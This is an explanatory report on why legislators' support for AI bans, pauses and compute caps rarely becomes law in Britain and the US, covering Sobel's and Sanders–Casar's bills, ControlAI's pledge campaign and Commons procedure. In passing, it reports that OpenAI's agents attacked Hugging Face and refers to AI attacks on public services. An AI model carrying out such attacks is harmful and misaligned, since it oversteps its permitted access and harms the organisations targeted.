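# Why legislators' support for limits on AI rarely becomes law

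## What legislators have asked for and the routes by which it could become law

In September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities across most tasks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the British bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American one. Neither had become law by early December. On the day Sobel presented his bill, Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it, though ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. The American bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it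 in the next one, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

Both bills had supporters. More than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government answered that a ban is not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Signing such a letter is a pledge, a public statement of support with no legal effect. Turning a pledge into law requires the consent of ministers, party managers, committee chairs, a second chamber, a head of government and sometimes foreign states, many of whom have signed nothing.

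### Bans, pauses and compute caps

Legislators' demands come in three kinds, which headlines tend to merge. A **ban** prohibits a defined kind of system with no end date, so that only a later law can lift it. Its scope depends heavily on the definition. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group ControlAI's draft of the text that Sobel took up, defines superintelligence by the damage it could do: an AI system that can seriously harm national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, starts from cognitive ability and covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance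 is much easier than far exceeding it, so two legislators who have both endorsed "a ban on superintelligence" may mean quite different systems.

A **pause**, or moratorium, is a legal halt to a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop a dangerous activity for a fixed period of up to six months, and could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An earlier Sanders bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to its commerce committee in March, would halt the building of data centres until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from AI. Whoever can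 meet such a condition controls when the pause ends. A president could prolong the Sanders–Casar pause by never staffing the department, and Congress could do so by never funding it.

A **compute cap** is a legal ceiling on the computing operations used to train an AI system. Neither bill contains a lasting one. The American bill uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the head of the new department would adjust each year, to define which systems the pause covers. The threshold works as a ceiling only while the pause lasts; afterwards a developer could exceed it with federal approval. ControlAI's draft sets no figure. It would require the Home Secretary to name computing power as a controlled resource, and it would require large suppliers designated by the minister to record who receives computing power and how much. A cap is attractive because inspectors can count operations more easily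 than they can judge intelligence. But better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a figure fixed in statute becomes outdated unless somebody has the power to revise it.

All three need much the same legal provisions: a prohibition, a threshold at which it starts to apply, someone to monitor that threshold, and penalties. Under ControlAI's British draft, the Home Secretary would do the monitoring and could send in inspectors and order work to stop. Sanders and Casar's American bill would create a cabinet-level department for the task. The British draft provides for imprisonment up to life and, for companies, fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call a corporate death penalty for firms.

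The British draft also does not make work carried out wholly abroad an offence, so foreign laboratories could continue under a ban confined to Britain. Both proposals therefore direct the government to seek international agreements, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic prohibition as a first step toward such an agreement.

### Four routes to a binding limit

Every British and American bill opens with a formula that lists the bodies enacting it. The British formula lists the King, the Lords and the Commons. The American one lists only the Senate and the House of Representatives, though the Constitution also requires Congress to present each bill to the president. Neither formula includes the people who decide whether a bill gets a vote, and who they are depends on the bill's route.

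The most direct route is **a member's own bill**. In Britain this is the private member's bill, which a member who is not a minister introduces in time set aside for such bills. It must pass several stages in the Commons and the same stages in the Lords. The two Houses then settle any amendments, and the King gives Royal Assent. UK Parliament (2026) tracks each bill through this sequence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says such bills very rarely become law because there is too little debating time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* adds that members often use them to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers. In the US every bill is formally a member's own and is easy to introduce, but the sponsor then needs the support of a committee, the leaders of the chamber, both chambers and the president.

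A member can instead propose **an amendment to someone else's bill**, which avoids having to find time for a new one. Members of the House of Lords tried this with a government bill on cyber security, proposing last-resort powers for ministers to shut down data centres or AI systems. The government rejected the idea, which does not automatically stop the amendments but makes them much less likely to become law (Mondaq, 2026). The American counterpart is the rider, a provision attached to a bill about a different or broader subject, ideally one that Congress can hardly let fail. Amending a bill is faster than introducing one, but the amendment can cover less because it has to fit the existing bill, and it becomes law only if that bill does.

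**A government bill** starts with ministers. In November 2026 a Commons select committee asked for one. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator able to pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. This request is narrower than Sobel's because it would create a power to halt AI development without itself halting any. The committee can recommend a bill, but only ministers can put it in the government's programme. The US has no exact equivalent, since an administration can draft a bill but a member of Congress must introduce it. A president can also act alone within existing powers. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 executive order by Donald Trump that set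 up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

The last route is **a treaty**, which the executive negotiates and other states must agree to before any legislature has a text to approve. Burnham has made an AI agreement the main aim of Britain's year chairing the G20. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives November 2027 as the target for signing this "Manchester compact", and reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The four principles in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* concern human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and public benefit. None of them is a ban, a pause or a cap, and the compact may turn out to be a non-binding political declaration. Even a binding treaty usually needs domestic legislation before it can be used to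 punish a company, and that legislation would have to pass by one of the other routes.

| Route | UK: whose consent, in order | US: whose consent, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Member's own bill | Those who control debating time; Commons; Lords; King (a formality) | Committee chair and committee; chamber leaders; House; Senate, where ending debate normally takes 60 of 100 votes; president, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto |
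| Amendment to another bill | Whoever rules on whether it fits the bill; the House where a member moves it; the other House; King | Leaders or committee who decide which amendments get a vote; that chamber; negotiators for both chambers; both chambers on the final text; president |
| Government bill | Responsible minister; Cabinet; Commons; Lords; King | No exact equivalent: a member introduces the administration's text, which then needs the consents in the first row |
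| Treaty | Government; other states; Parliament, where the Commons can hold up ratification; both Houses again for any domestic law | President; other states; two-thirds of senators present; both chambers and the president for any domestic law |

The order is simplified. For instance, an American bill can start in either chamber or in both at once, and both chambers must agree on the same text.

### Who controls the chamber

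The columns differ because the two constitutions set up different relationships between the executive and the legislature. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Canada's, the government holds office because it has the confidence of the elected chamber. Its ministers normally lead the largest party there, set most of the timetable and can count on party discipline in most votes. A minister who wants a limit on AI can therefore expect to get most of the time and votes it needs in the Commons, while a backbencher (a member who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson) has to ask the government for nearly all of them. Defenders of this arrangement point out that voters chose a government on a programme, that time is short, and that people know whom to blame for the result. Critics object that ministers can let a proposal with wide cross-party support die because they prefer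 to spend the time on something else.

American voters elect the president, the House and the Senate separately, and rival parties often hold them, so a bill that one of them supports can still fail. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control, with a president who resisted greater oversight. The midterm elections of November 2026 did not change the president, but Democrats won both chambers, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and will choose the committee chairs and floor leaders from January.

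Trump remains president, however, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even with a Democratic majority, the bill might not have the votes to pass. Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December, but Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president has the power to do so.

The case for dividing power in this way is that a sweeping law should need broad and lasting agreement. AI limits are a fair example of laws that need such scrutiny. ControlAI's draft, which includes life sentences, would have courts presume a substantial risk of building superintelligence whenever a developer's work had materially improved certain skills, including cyberattack and the manipulation of people. Someone should ask how much ordinary research this presumption would cover. But the same division of power also lets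 a determined minority, or one official, hold up a measure that most legislators and most voters want.

### Veto points

A **veto point** is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal by refusing consent or by doing nothing. Doing nothing is often easier. A committee chair who never schedules a bill stops it as surely as a president who vetoes it, and no vote is held.

*An illustration, with invented numbers.* Suppose a proposal needs five consents, each has a 60% chance, and each is independent of the others. The chance of getting all five is

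0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or about 8%.

Each of the five is more likely than not to agree, yet the proposal still fails more than nine times in ten. Making one of them certain to agree raises its chance of success only to about 13%. For the proposal to have an even chance, each of the five would have to be about 87% likely to agree.

Real consents are not independent, partly because the same people often control several stages, so the 8% is not a forecast for any bill. If a government's decision settled four of the five consents at once, the proposal would need only two separate agreements, and at 60% each its chance would be 36%. A government's backing therefore matters a great deal at Westminster, where it brings debating time, a disciplined vote in the Commons and a strong position in the Lords. A government that refuses can likewise block those stages together.

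A single event, such as an AI agent breaking into a public service, may also change the minds of a minister, a committee chair and a hundred backbenchers in the same week. People also consider what those who decide after them will do. A chair may see little point in using committee time on a bill that the president has promised to veto. Occasionally, though, members vote for a popular measure because they expect somebody else to stop it, and their support is then weak evidence that later decision-makers will agree.

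### What counts as success

This report counts legislators as successful only when a binding rule is in force that developers must obey and somebody can enforce. Most of what legislators have obtained on AI limits so far falls short of that. In December 2025 members of the Commons debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members may not call a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). A month later a peer urged ministers to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 19 November 2026 Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru member, led a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber itself. None of these debates placed a new legal duty on developers. A non-binding resolution,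 in which a chamber votes to state its opinion, would not have changed the law either.

Such steps can still help lead to a law. Eleven days after Lake's debate, Prime Minister Burnham promised to seek an international agreement. The debate may have had little to do with his decision, however. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* links Lake's renewed call to a cyberattack on a government department.

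Passing a law is not quite enough to meet the standard for a binding limit. ControlAI's draft bill would come into force three months after Royal Assent, and the precautions it requires of developers would be undefined until the Home Secretary wrote the regulations. A narrower law can meet the standard where a ban does not. If it gives a regulator the legal power to stop a training run, that power is a binding limit from the day it takes effect, even if the regulator has yet to use it.

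## What a pledge commits a legislator to, and how far support is from a majority

Since late 2024 ControlAI has briefed British politicians one at a time and asked them to sign a short statement. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and urge the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. On 11 November 2025 ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter, less than a week after announcing that it had 85. It had more than 100 by December, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, and 125 by 5 May 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the latest published figure, "more than 125", on 30 July.

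### Who the supporters are

Only some of these people, whom news reports call UK lawmakers, can vote in the House of Commons. In May, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed 44 MPs (excluding one duplicate entry), 44 members of the House of Lords and 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. That makes 120, slightly short of the reported 125. The devolved members cannot vote on a Westminster bill, and some may no longer be legislators, because Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May, two days after the count of 125.

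The Commons has 650 seats. The Speaker and three deputies do not vote, and the seven Sinn Féin members elected in 2024 do not take their seats. That leaves 639 possible voters, so 320 votes are enough for a majority even if everyone votes. The 44 MPs are 14% of those 320.

Twenty-five of the 44 won their seats for Labour in 2024, when the party took 411. All four Plaid Cymru members and all four Greens elected that year signed, so ControlAI has little more support to gain from either party. Only three Conservatives and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats elected in 2024 were on the list. Most of the votes still needed for a majority would have to come from the large parties, whose managers can offer their members the most and withhold the most from them.

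### When the request gets harder

An MP could consistently sign the statement and vote against Alex Sobel's ban, because the statement does not mention a prohibition. "Binding regulation" might mean compulsory safety tests or a licence. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out that Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, so a Labour member who signs is asking the government to keep that promise.

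In a letter of 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers backed Sobel's bill. The signatories, 15 of them former ministers, also want Britain to use its G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing", Stan reports.

Much of the drop from 125 names to about 70 comes from counting different groups. Only MPs and peers signed the letter, and 93 of the statement's 125 supporters sat at Westminster, so the like-for-like fall is about a quarter at most. Even that fall may not reflect the harder request. ControlAI spent sixteen months collecting names for the statement, while the letter is dated three days after Sobel presented his bill, so some supporters may never have seen it. In between, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which may have raised the letter's total. At least one signatory, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, was not among the statement's supporters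 in May. Measuring the effect of the harder request would require putting both texts to the same members in the same week.

Support looks even smaller when members have to put their names to legislative text. In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to give ministers shutdown powers like those peers sought in the cyber security bill. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter of the number who had signed the statement by May. This is weak evidence that the others would have voted no, because sponsors don't always seek a long list. In September a cross-party committee chaired by Sobel called for a much more general AI law, with duties graded by risk, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Many more of his colleagues could accept that request than the ban he was leading the campaign for.

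### An evaluation of the campaign

The fullest assessment of ControlAI's outreach, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, is not independent. Both writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The writers disclose all this and invite criticism.

The evaluation compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British ones on how fast each recruited politicians, how many staff it used and what advantages it had at the start. ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts and about three people working on Parliament. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign, 48.5% signed after a meeting. The evaluation estimates that ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, or 31 for each member of that team, and found that only two of the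 other campaigns matched this pace.

That ranking depends on who is counted. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI signed up 44 in sixteen months, or 33 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, signed up 192 in about five and a half years, or 35 a year, with one or two people on parliamentary work. Among MPs, ControlAI was no quicker than Zero Hour, though it was still quick for a newcomer with an unfamiliar cause.

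lgonza and the co-author credit the campaign with two debates in the Lords and with Sobel's amendment, and they think it was the main reason members spoke publicly about extinction risk. They could not establish how many would have come to that view anyway, or whether another organisation could repeat the result. They also accept that signatures are not policy. Nor do signatures last: a network of Conservative MPs who backed environmental principles fell from more than 130 members to 49 at the 2024 election.

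### How well names predict votes and laws

The same comparison gives a rough idea of how often legislators' signatures lead to law, though three campaigns are too few for a success rate. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs, 64% of the House, to sign a motion calling for a climate law. Ministers announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became the Climate Change Act 2008. Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, but no Act has followed. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on EU membership. In October 2011 the Commons rejected a motion for one by 483 votes to 111, although 81 Conservatives defied their party and a poll had found 61% of the public in favour. The referendum was held in 2016, after the Conservative leadership had adopted the policy. In both successful campaigns, the law followed a government's decision to take up the cause.

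When American legislators cosponsor a bill, they endorse a specific text. In 2021 and 2022, more than 300 of the 435 members of the House cosponsored the Social Security Fairness Act, a bill to raise some public employees' pensions, but it never reached a vote. In the next Congress it had about 330 cosponsors. After 218 members signed a petition to force it out of committee, the House passed it by 327 votes to 75, and it became law in January 2025. Cosponsorship predicted the eventual vote almost exactly, but not when the bill would become law. Pension increases are easy to endorse, so cosponsorship may predict votes less accurately for a ban that carries prison sentences.

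### Why a supporter might vote no

Party managers, known as whips, tell MPs how to vote and can recommend punishment for those who refuse. In July 2024 Labour suspended John McDonnell and six other MPs from the parliamentary party for voting against the government on child benefits. A year later it suspended Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman and one other MP after repeated rebellions. The four MPs named here all signed ControlAI's statement. They might well resist pressure from the whips, but their willingness to rebel is little evidence of what the other 21 Labour signatories would do. Defenders of whipping argue that a government needs to be able to rely on its own MPs to carry out its programme.

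Ministers have even less freedom, because collective responsibility requires them to vote with the government or resign, whatever they signed as backbenchers. The law allows up to 95 ministers to sit in the Commons, which is nearly a third of the votes needed for a majority. The convention keeps the government answerable as a whole, but it also means a campaign can lose a vote when one of its supporters becomes a minister.

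Members also have other demands on their time. The contributor to LabourList, who had signed a call for an international prohibition, blamed "competing priorities" for the government's failure to introduce its promised AI bill. An MP with the same priorities may agree about superintelligence and still spend an afternoon on a hospital closure. Signing takes a minute and carries some risk, because a politician who talks about human extinction may be ridiculed, but voting against one's party is usually riskier.

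Some would also vote no on the merits, because they share the aim of Sobel's bill but object to its penalties or its breadth.

### Lobbying, election money and voters

The companies that would have to obey a limit direct most of their lobbying at the people who can introduce one. Using official disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. The comparison with ControlAI is uneven because the group was concentrating on backbenchers and peers at the time. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job, and the count shows that industry had access to ministers but not whether it influenced them.

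ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, told City AM that AI companies lobby governments to stall regulation, but some of them also publicly call for rules. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety methods improve, while Sanders wants a permanent prohibition. A company with OpenAI's position has reason to lobby for a weaker law as well as against a strong one.

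American AI companies and investors also spend money on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. A fund of that size may deter legislators from supporting limits on AI even if it never campaigns against them, which makes its effect hard to measure.

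Polls show that Americans favour limits on AI, at least in the abstract. In a 2025 poll, about 64% said that nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable, and 5% wanted fast, unregulated development, according to Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, also organised an open letter calling for a prohibition. People who tell a pollster they support limits may not change their vote over the issue.

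The best evidence on that harder measure comes from the midterm elections of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the finding doesn't separate the two subjects. Communities also voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them, but Landes says the main worries were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A legislator could satisfy many of those voters with a planning rule that doesn't address superintelligence. For Britain, the evidence is mainly the prime minister's impression. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since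 July.

### Blocked majority or absent majority

When most legislators do not want a limit, it fails for lack of support rather than because of procedure. On present numbers, this better explains why Britain has no ban. Even if all 70 or so signatories of the September letter were MPs, they would make up less than a quarter of a Commons majority.

The number of signatories is a minimum count of supporters, however, because ControlAI has not met most MPs. If its 48.5% success rate held for all 639 who can vote, about 310 would sign the statement, just short of a majority. That estimate is surely too high, since MPs who agree to a meeting are more sympathetic than average, and even those signatures would show support for regulation rather than for a ban. An older survey, described in Boyd-Wallis's 2023 *We can’t base artificial intelligence laws off of the risks*, found that only 14% of MPs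 would put growth and innovation ahead of safety. This also suggests wide sympathy for some kind of rule, but it doesn't show how many MPs would support a ban.

At Westminster the two explanations also overlap. Many Labour MPs would vote for or against a ban as the government told them to, so ministers who refuse their support may be preventing a majority from forming.

Several signs help to tell the two cases apart:

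| What to look for | A majority exists but is blocked | There is no majority |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the bill or amendment itself | Close to the number needed, or above it | Far below it, even after a long campaign |
| How opponents treat a vote | They avoid one or use up the time | They allow one, expecting to win |
| A free vote, in which whips give no instructions | The measure passes or nearly does | It loses clearly |
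| Concessions | Leaders offer a weaker law to draw supporters away | Leaders feel no need to offer anything |
| A change in who controls the agenda | The measure starts to move | It stays where it was |

No single row shows whether a bill had majority support. Leaders also keep hopeless bills off the agenda to save time, so a bill can go without a vote whether or not a majority supports it.

The last row will soon be tested in the United States. When Sanders reintroduces his ban in January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. A bill needs 218 votes if every member takes part, so the party could lose 41 of its own members and still pass one. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day, according to The Standard. But Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special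 House panel on AI in order to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The chairs are the obstacle if the ban gathers 218 cosponsors and none of them gives it a hearing, whereas only 40 cosponsors after months of effort would mean the sponsors have yet to persuade their own party.

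## Introducing a private member's bill in the UK and Canada

Any British MP outside the government can introduce a bill, and members introduce well over a hundred in a typical session (the parliamentary year). Introduction is a formality, but the bill then needs a second reading, a debate and vote on its principle, before a committee can examine it line by line. Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament* calls second reading the most difficult hurdle for these bills because the House has so little time to debate them. By contrast, every government bill since 1986 has passed second reading.

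### Ballot bills and the rest

A private member's bill can start in four ways, and the choice largely settles its place in the queue for time.

**Ballot bills** have the best chance of becoming law. Early in each session, officials randomly draw the names of 20 members, whose bills get priority for debating time. The top seven names matter most, because each can normally take first place on one of the seven Fridays that the House keeps mainly for second readings. Conservative Damian Hinds's ballot bill this session, the *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), would register the operators of certain automated software and regulate how it gathers other people's online material. It is far more modest than Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and has priority over it.

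Sobel used the **ten minute rule**. On most Tuesdays and Wednesdays, one member may speak for ten minutes in favour of a new bill, and one opponent may speak for ten minutes against it. The slot comes early in the day's business, when journalists are watching, but using it gives the bill no debating time afterwards. Some of these bills never get a text. For example, UK Parliament's *Housing Estates Bill*, the official record of one from the 2024–26 session, has no papers attached.

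MPs can also introduce a **presentation bill** without making a speech, and it joins the same queue behind the ballot bills. A **Lords bill** has the longest route. A peer can introduce one at any time, and the Lords holds its own ballot to decide which come first. A bill that passes the Lords still needs an MP to take it up, and it then waits behind bills that reached the Commons earlier.

In 2022–23, an unusually productive session, 24 private members' bills became law, most of them with ministers' support. Such counts are a poor guide to a campaigner's chances. Government departments offer ballot winners small, ready-made bills that ministers want but lack the time to pass themselves, so some of the ballot bills that succeed are really the government's. Many ten minute rule and presentation bills, by contrast, fail because their sponsors only wanted publicity. A bill that a campaign group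 has written and ministers oppose has worse odds than the average for its type.

### A Friday in the Commons

The UK House of Commons sets aside 13 Fridays for private members' bills in a session of normal length. It sits from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm on each, a total of 65 hours, and takes the day's bills in order. Debate on the first bill can fill all five hours. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed 22 bills for 13 November 2026, which would have had under 14 minutes each if the time had been divided equally. Thirteen of them belonged to one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch.

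Opponents of a bill can **talk it out** by speaking until 2.30, when the debate stops without a vote and the bill goes to the back of the queue. Supporters can try to stop this by moving the **closure**, a proposal to end the debate and vote on the bill. It needs the Speaker's permission and the votes of at least 100 MPs. Most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies, so finding 100 is hard even for a popular cause. The 44 MPs on ControlAI's list in May would have been too few even if all of them had attended.

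At 2.30 a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that the House has not reached. Each can still get a second reading without debate, unless a single member shouts "Object". The member need not give a reason, and Hansard, the official record, doesn't name the objector. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025), which reproduces Hansard, shows bills on abusive lawsuits, ticket sales and garden peat being blocked this way within a minute or two.

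For a bill low on the list, having no opponents matters more than having many supporters. Occasionally nobody objects, and the bill passes second reading. This happened on 16 May 2025 to a bill to let some court hearings take place remotely, according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 16th May 2025* (2025). Although it was only a presentation bill, by February 2026 it had completed its report stage, when the whole House considers amendments, and its third reading was due in April (Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* gives the dates). The Climate and Nature Bill lapsed, even though its campaign had recruited 192 MPs. Its second reading debate broke off in January 2025. Somebody objected when the bill came up again later that year, and the next date on the record was 29 May 2026, as Westminster Brief shows. The session ended before then.

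A private member's bill can stall even after MPs vote for it. If the bill would require public spending, the Commons must pass a **money resolution** before the committee can deal with the spending, and only a minister can move one. In December 2017 Afzal Khan's bill on constituency boundaries won its second reading by 229 votes to 44, but ministers withheld the resolution, and for months the committee met only to adjourn. A private member's bill also falls if it hasn't passed by the end of the session, and the backbencher has to start again, whereas the government can carry its own bills over to the next session.

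### Sobel's superintelligence bill

ControlAI wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's page on the draft. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons, he said in his speech that superintelligent AI on British soil would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and he argued for a ban on grounds of national sovereignty.

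ControlAI's draft text, published in May, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, which it defines by its threat to national security. The draft covers both reckless and deliberate development. Anyone charged with deliberate development could not use as a defence that the work was meant to do good or followed a voluntary safety code.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the bill would affect developers first through its controls on "precursors", the things that bring one closer. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep records, and developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's skill at cyberattack, manipulating people, obtaining money or developing dangerous technology. Automated AI research would be illegal, with a maximum sentence of life, the same as for building superintelligence. The ban would apply where AI systems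 do a substantial part of the research and no person has approved the aims and methods before each important stage.

That clause could apply to work that AI companies expect to do soon. Lord Tarassenko said in a Lords debate in June that Anthropic put the chance of AI improving itself by 2028 at more than 50%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). An MP who thinks the bill bans a distant technology might be surprised that it could stop a research method within two years.

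The Home Secretary would also have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, and convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Ministers would still decide what to offer and accept in the negotiations. Inspectors, meetings and a register of computing suppliers cost money, so even if the bill passed its second reading, it would probably be left waiting for a money resolution from a government that opposes it.

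The bill has not got that far. Mondaq gave 13 November as the date for second reading, but the bill was not among the 22 on the agenda that day, and the House did not debate it. The most likely explanation is that Sobel postponed it. The member in charge of a bill can do this with a simple instruction, and Parallel Parliament's *Friday 14th March 2025* (2025) records one member doing so. Sobel would have lost little by postponing, because a bill at the end of that queue would have needed every opponent in the chamber, including the government whips, to keep quiet.

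Mondaq doubts that the bill will go much further, though it does not expect the next session to begin before late 2027. Sobel can try again on many Fridays before then, but the bill's place in the queue will not improve.

Sobel may not judge the bill only by whether it passes. Writing for PoliticsHome in July, he said it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", and he asked for AI safety to feature in Britain's G20 presidency. By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had made an AI agreement the main aim of that presidency. This met Sobel's request, although the summer's AI attacks had given Burnham his own reasons to seek an agreement.

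### Lord Holmes's two attempts

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would set up an AI authority and put principles such as transparency and fairness into law, but it contains no ban or pause.

The first version won a place in the Lords ballot and passed the House of Lords quickly. Holmes introduced it in November 2023, peers gave it a second reading in March 2024, and in April they agreed to skip the committee stage. It passed third reading on 10 May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. Two weeks later Parliament closed for a general election, and the bill lapsed before MPs had debated it.

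At that third reading, Holmes thanked the two main opposition parties, Labour and the Liberal Democrats, for backing all of the bill's principles, as Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024) records. Labour took office eight weeks later. Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025, but this time it never reached a second reading, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). The session continued for more than a year after the bill was reintroduced. Parliament's database still lists it as neither withdrawn nor defeated.

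Labour had not broken a promise to pass this bill, since agreeing with principles commits a party to very little. But an opposition party can support a backbench bill without giving anything up, and once in office it has to find time for that bill alongside its own bills.

In June 2026 Holmes had only an hour's debate on whether a bill was needed. Lord Tarassenko said he had proposed one to make the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, independent of ministers, but it was not drawn in the Lords ballot. Other peers disagreed about what a law should contain and whether to have one. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a short law giving principles to existing regulators and opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Young of Acton opposed further regulation, which he said would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. In 2024 the Lords had passed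 the first bill without going through its clauses in committee, where such disagreements usually emerge.

### Time and neutrality

Private members have changed British law on matters more contentious than AI. In July 1966 Leo Abse used the ten minute rule, the same route as Sobel, to introduce a bill to decriminalise sex between men in England and Wales. David Steel, who had come third in the ballot, introduced a bill to legalise abortion. Both became law in 1967. Harold Wilson's government was officially neutral on both bills, but it gave them extra time, including sittings through the night, so opponents could not block them by using up the time for debate.

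The government was neutral on the recent assisted dying bills, and there was less time for them. In 2015 Rob Marris came first in the ballot with a bill to let terminally ill people obtain help to die, and the Commons rejected it by 330 votes to 118. Kim Leadbeater came first in 2024 with a similar proposal, and MPs voted for it that November by 330 to 275. Coming first in the ballot got both members a clear decision, which most sponsors don't get.

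Leadbeater's bill needed much more than a day for debate. Ministers let Labour MPs vote freely, provided the money resolution and had officials help draft the bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2025) lists it at the top of the agenda again on 20 June 2025, and it passed its third reading that afternoon by 314 votes to 291.

The bill slowed down in the Lords. Peers gave it a second reading on 19 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*, and began the committee stage in November. They tabled more than a thousand amendments, and the Lords has no routine way of limiting debate on them. On 23 January 2026 Lord Kennedy, the government's chief whip in the Lords, was still looking for more debating time. He told peers, who had objected to sitting past three o'clock on Fridays, that he had considered Thursday evenings as one option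 (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 23rd January 2026*, 2026). The bill was then 15 months old, and the session was due to end in the spring. Ministers were neutral and had not tried to stop the bill, but they had not given it the kind of help that Abse and Steel received.

Sobel's bill starts from a worse position than any of these because the government opposes it. Parties also traditionally let MPs vote by conscience on abortion and assisted dying, but they have no such tradition for AI, so they would probably whip a vote on a ban. Persuading ministers even to be neutral would help Sobel more than another fifty signatures.

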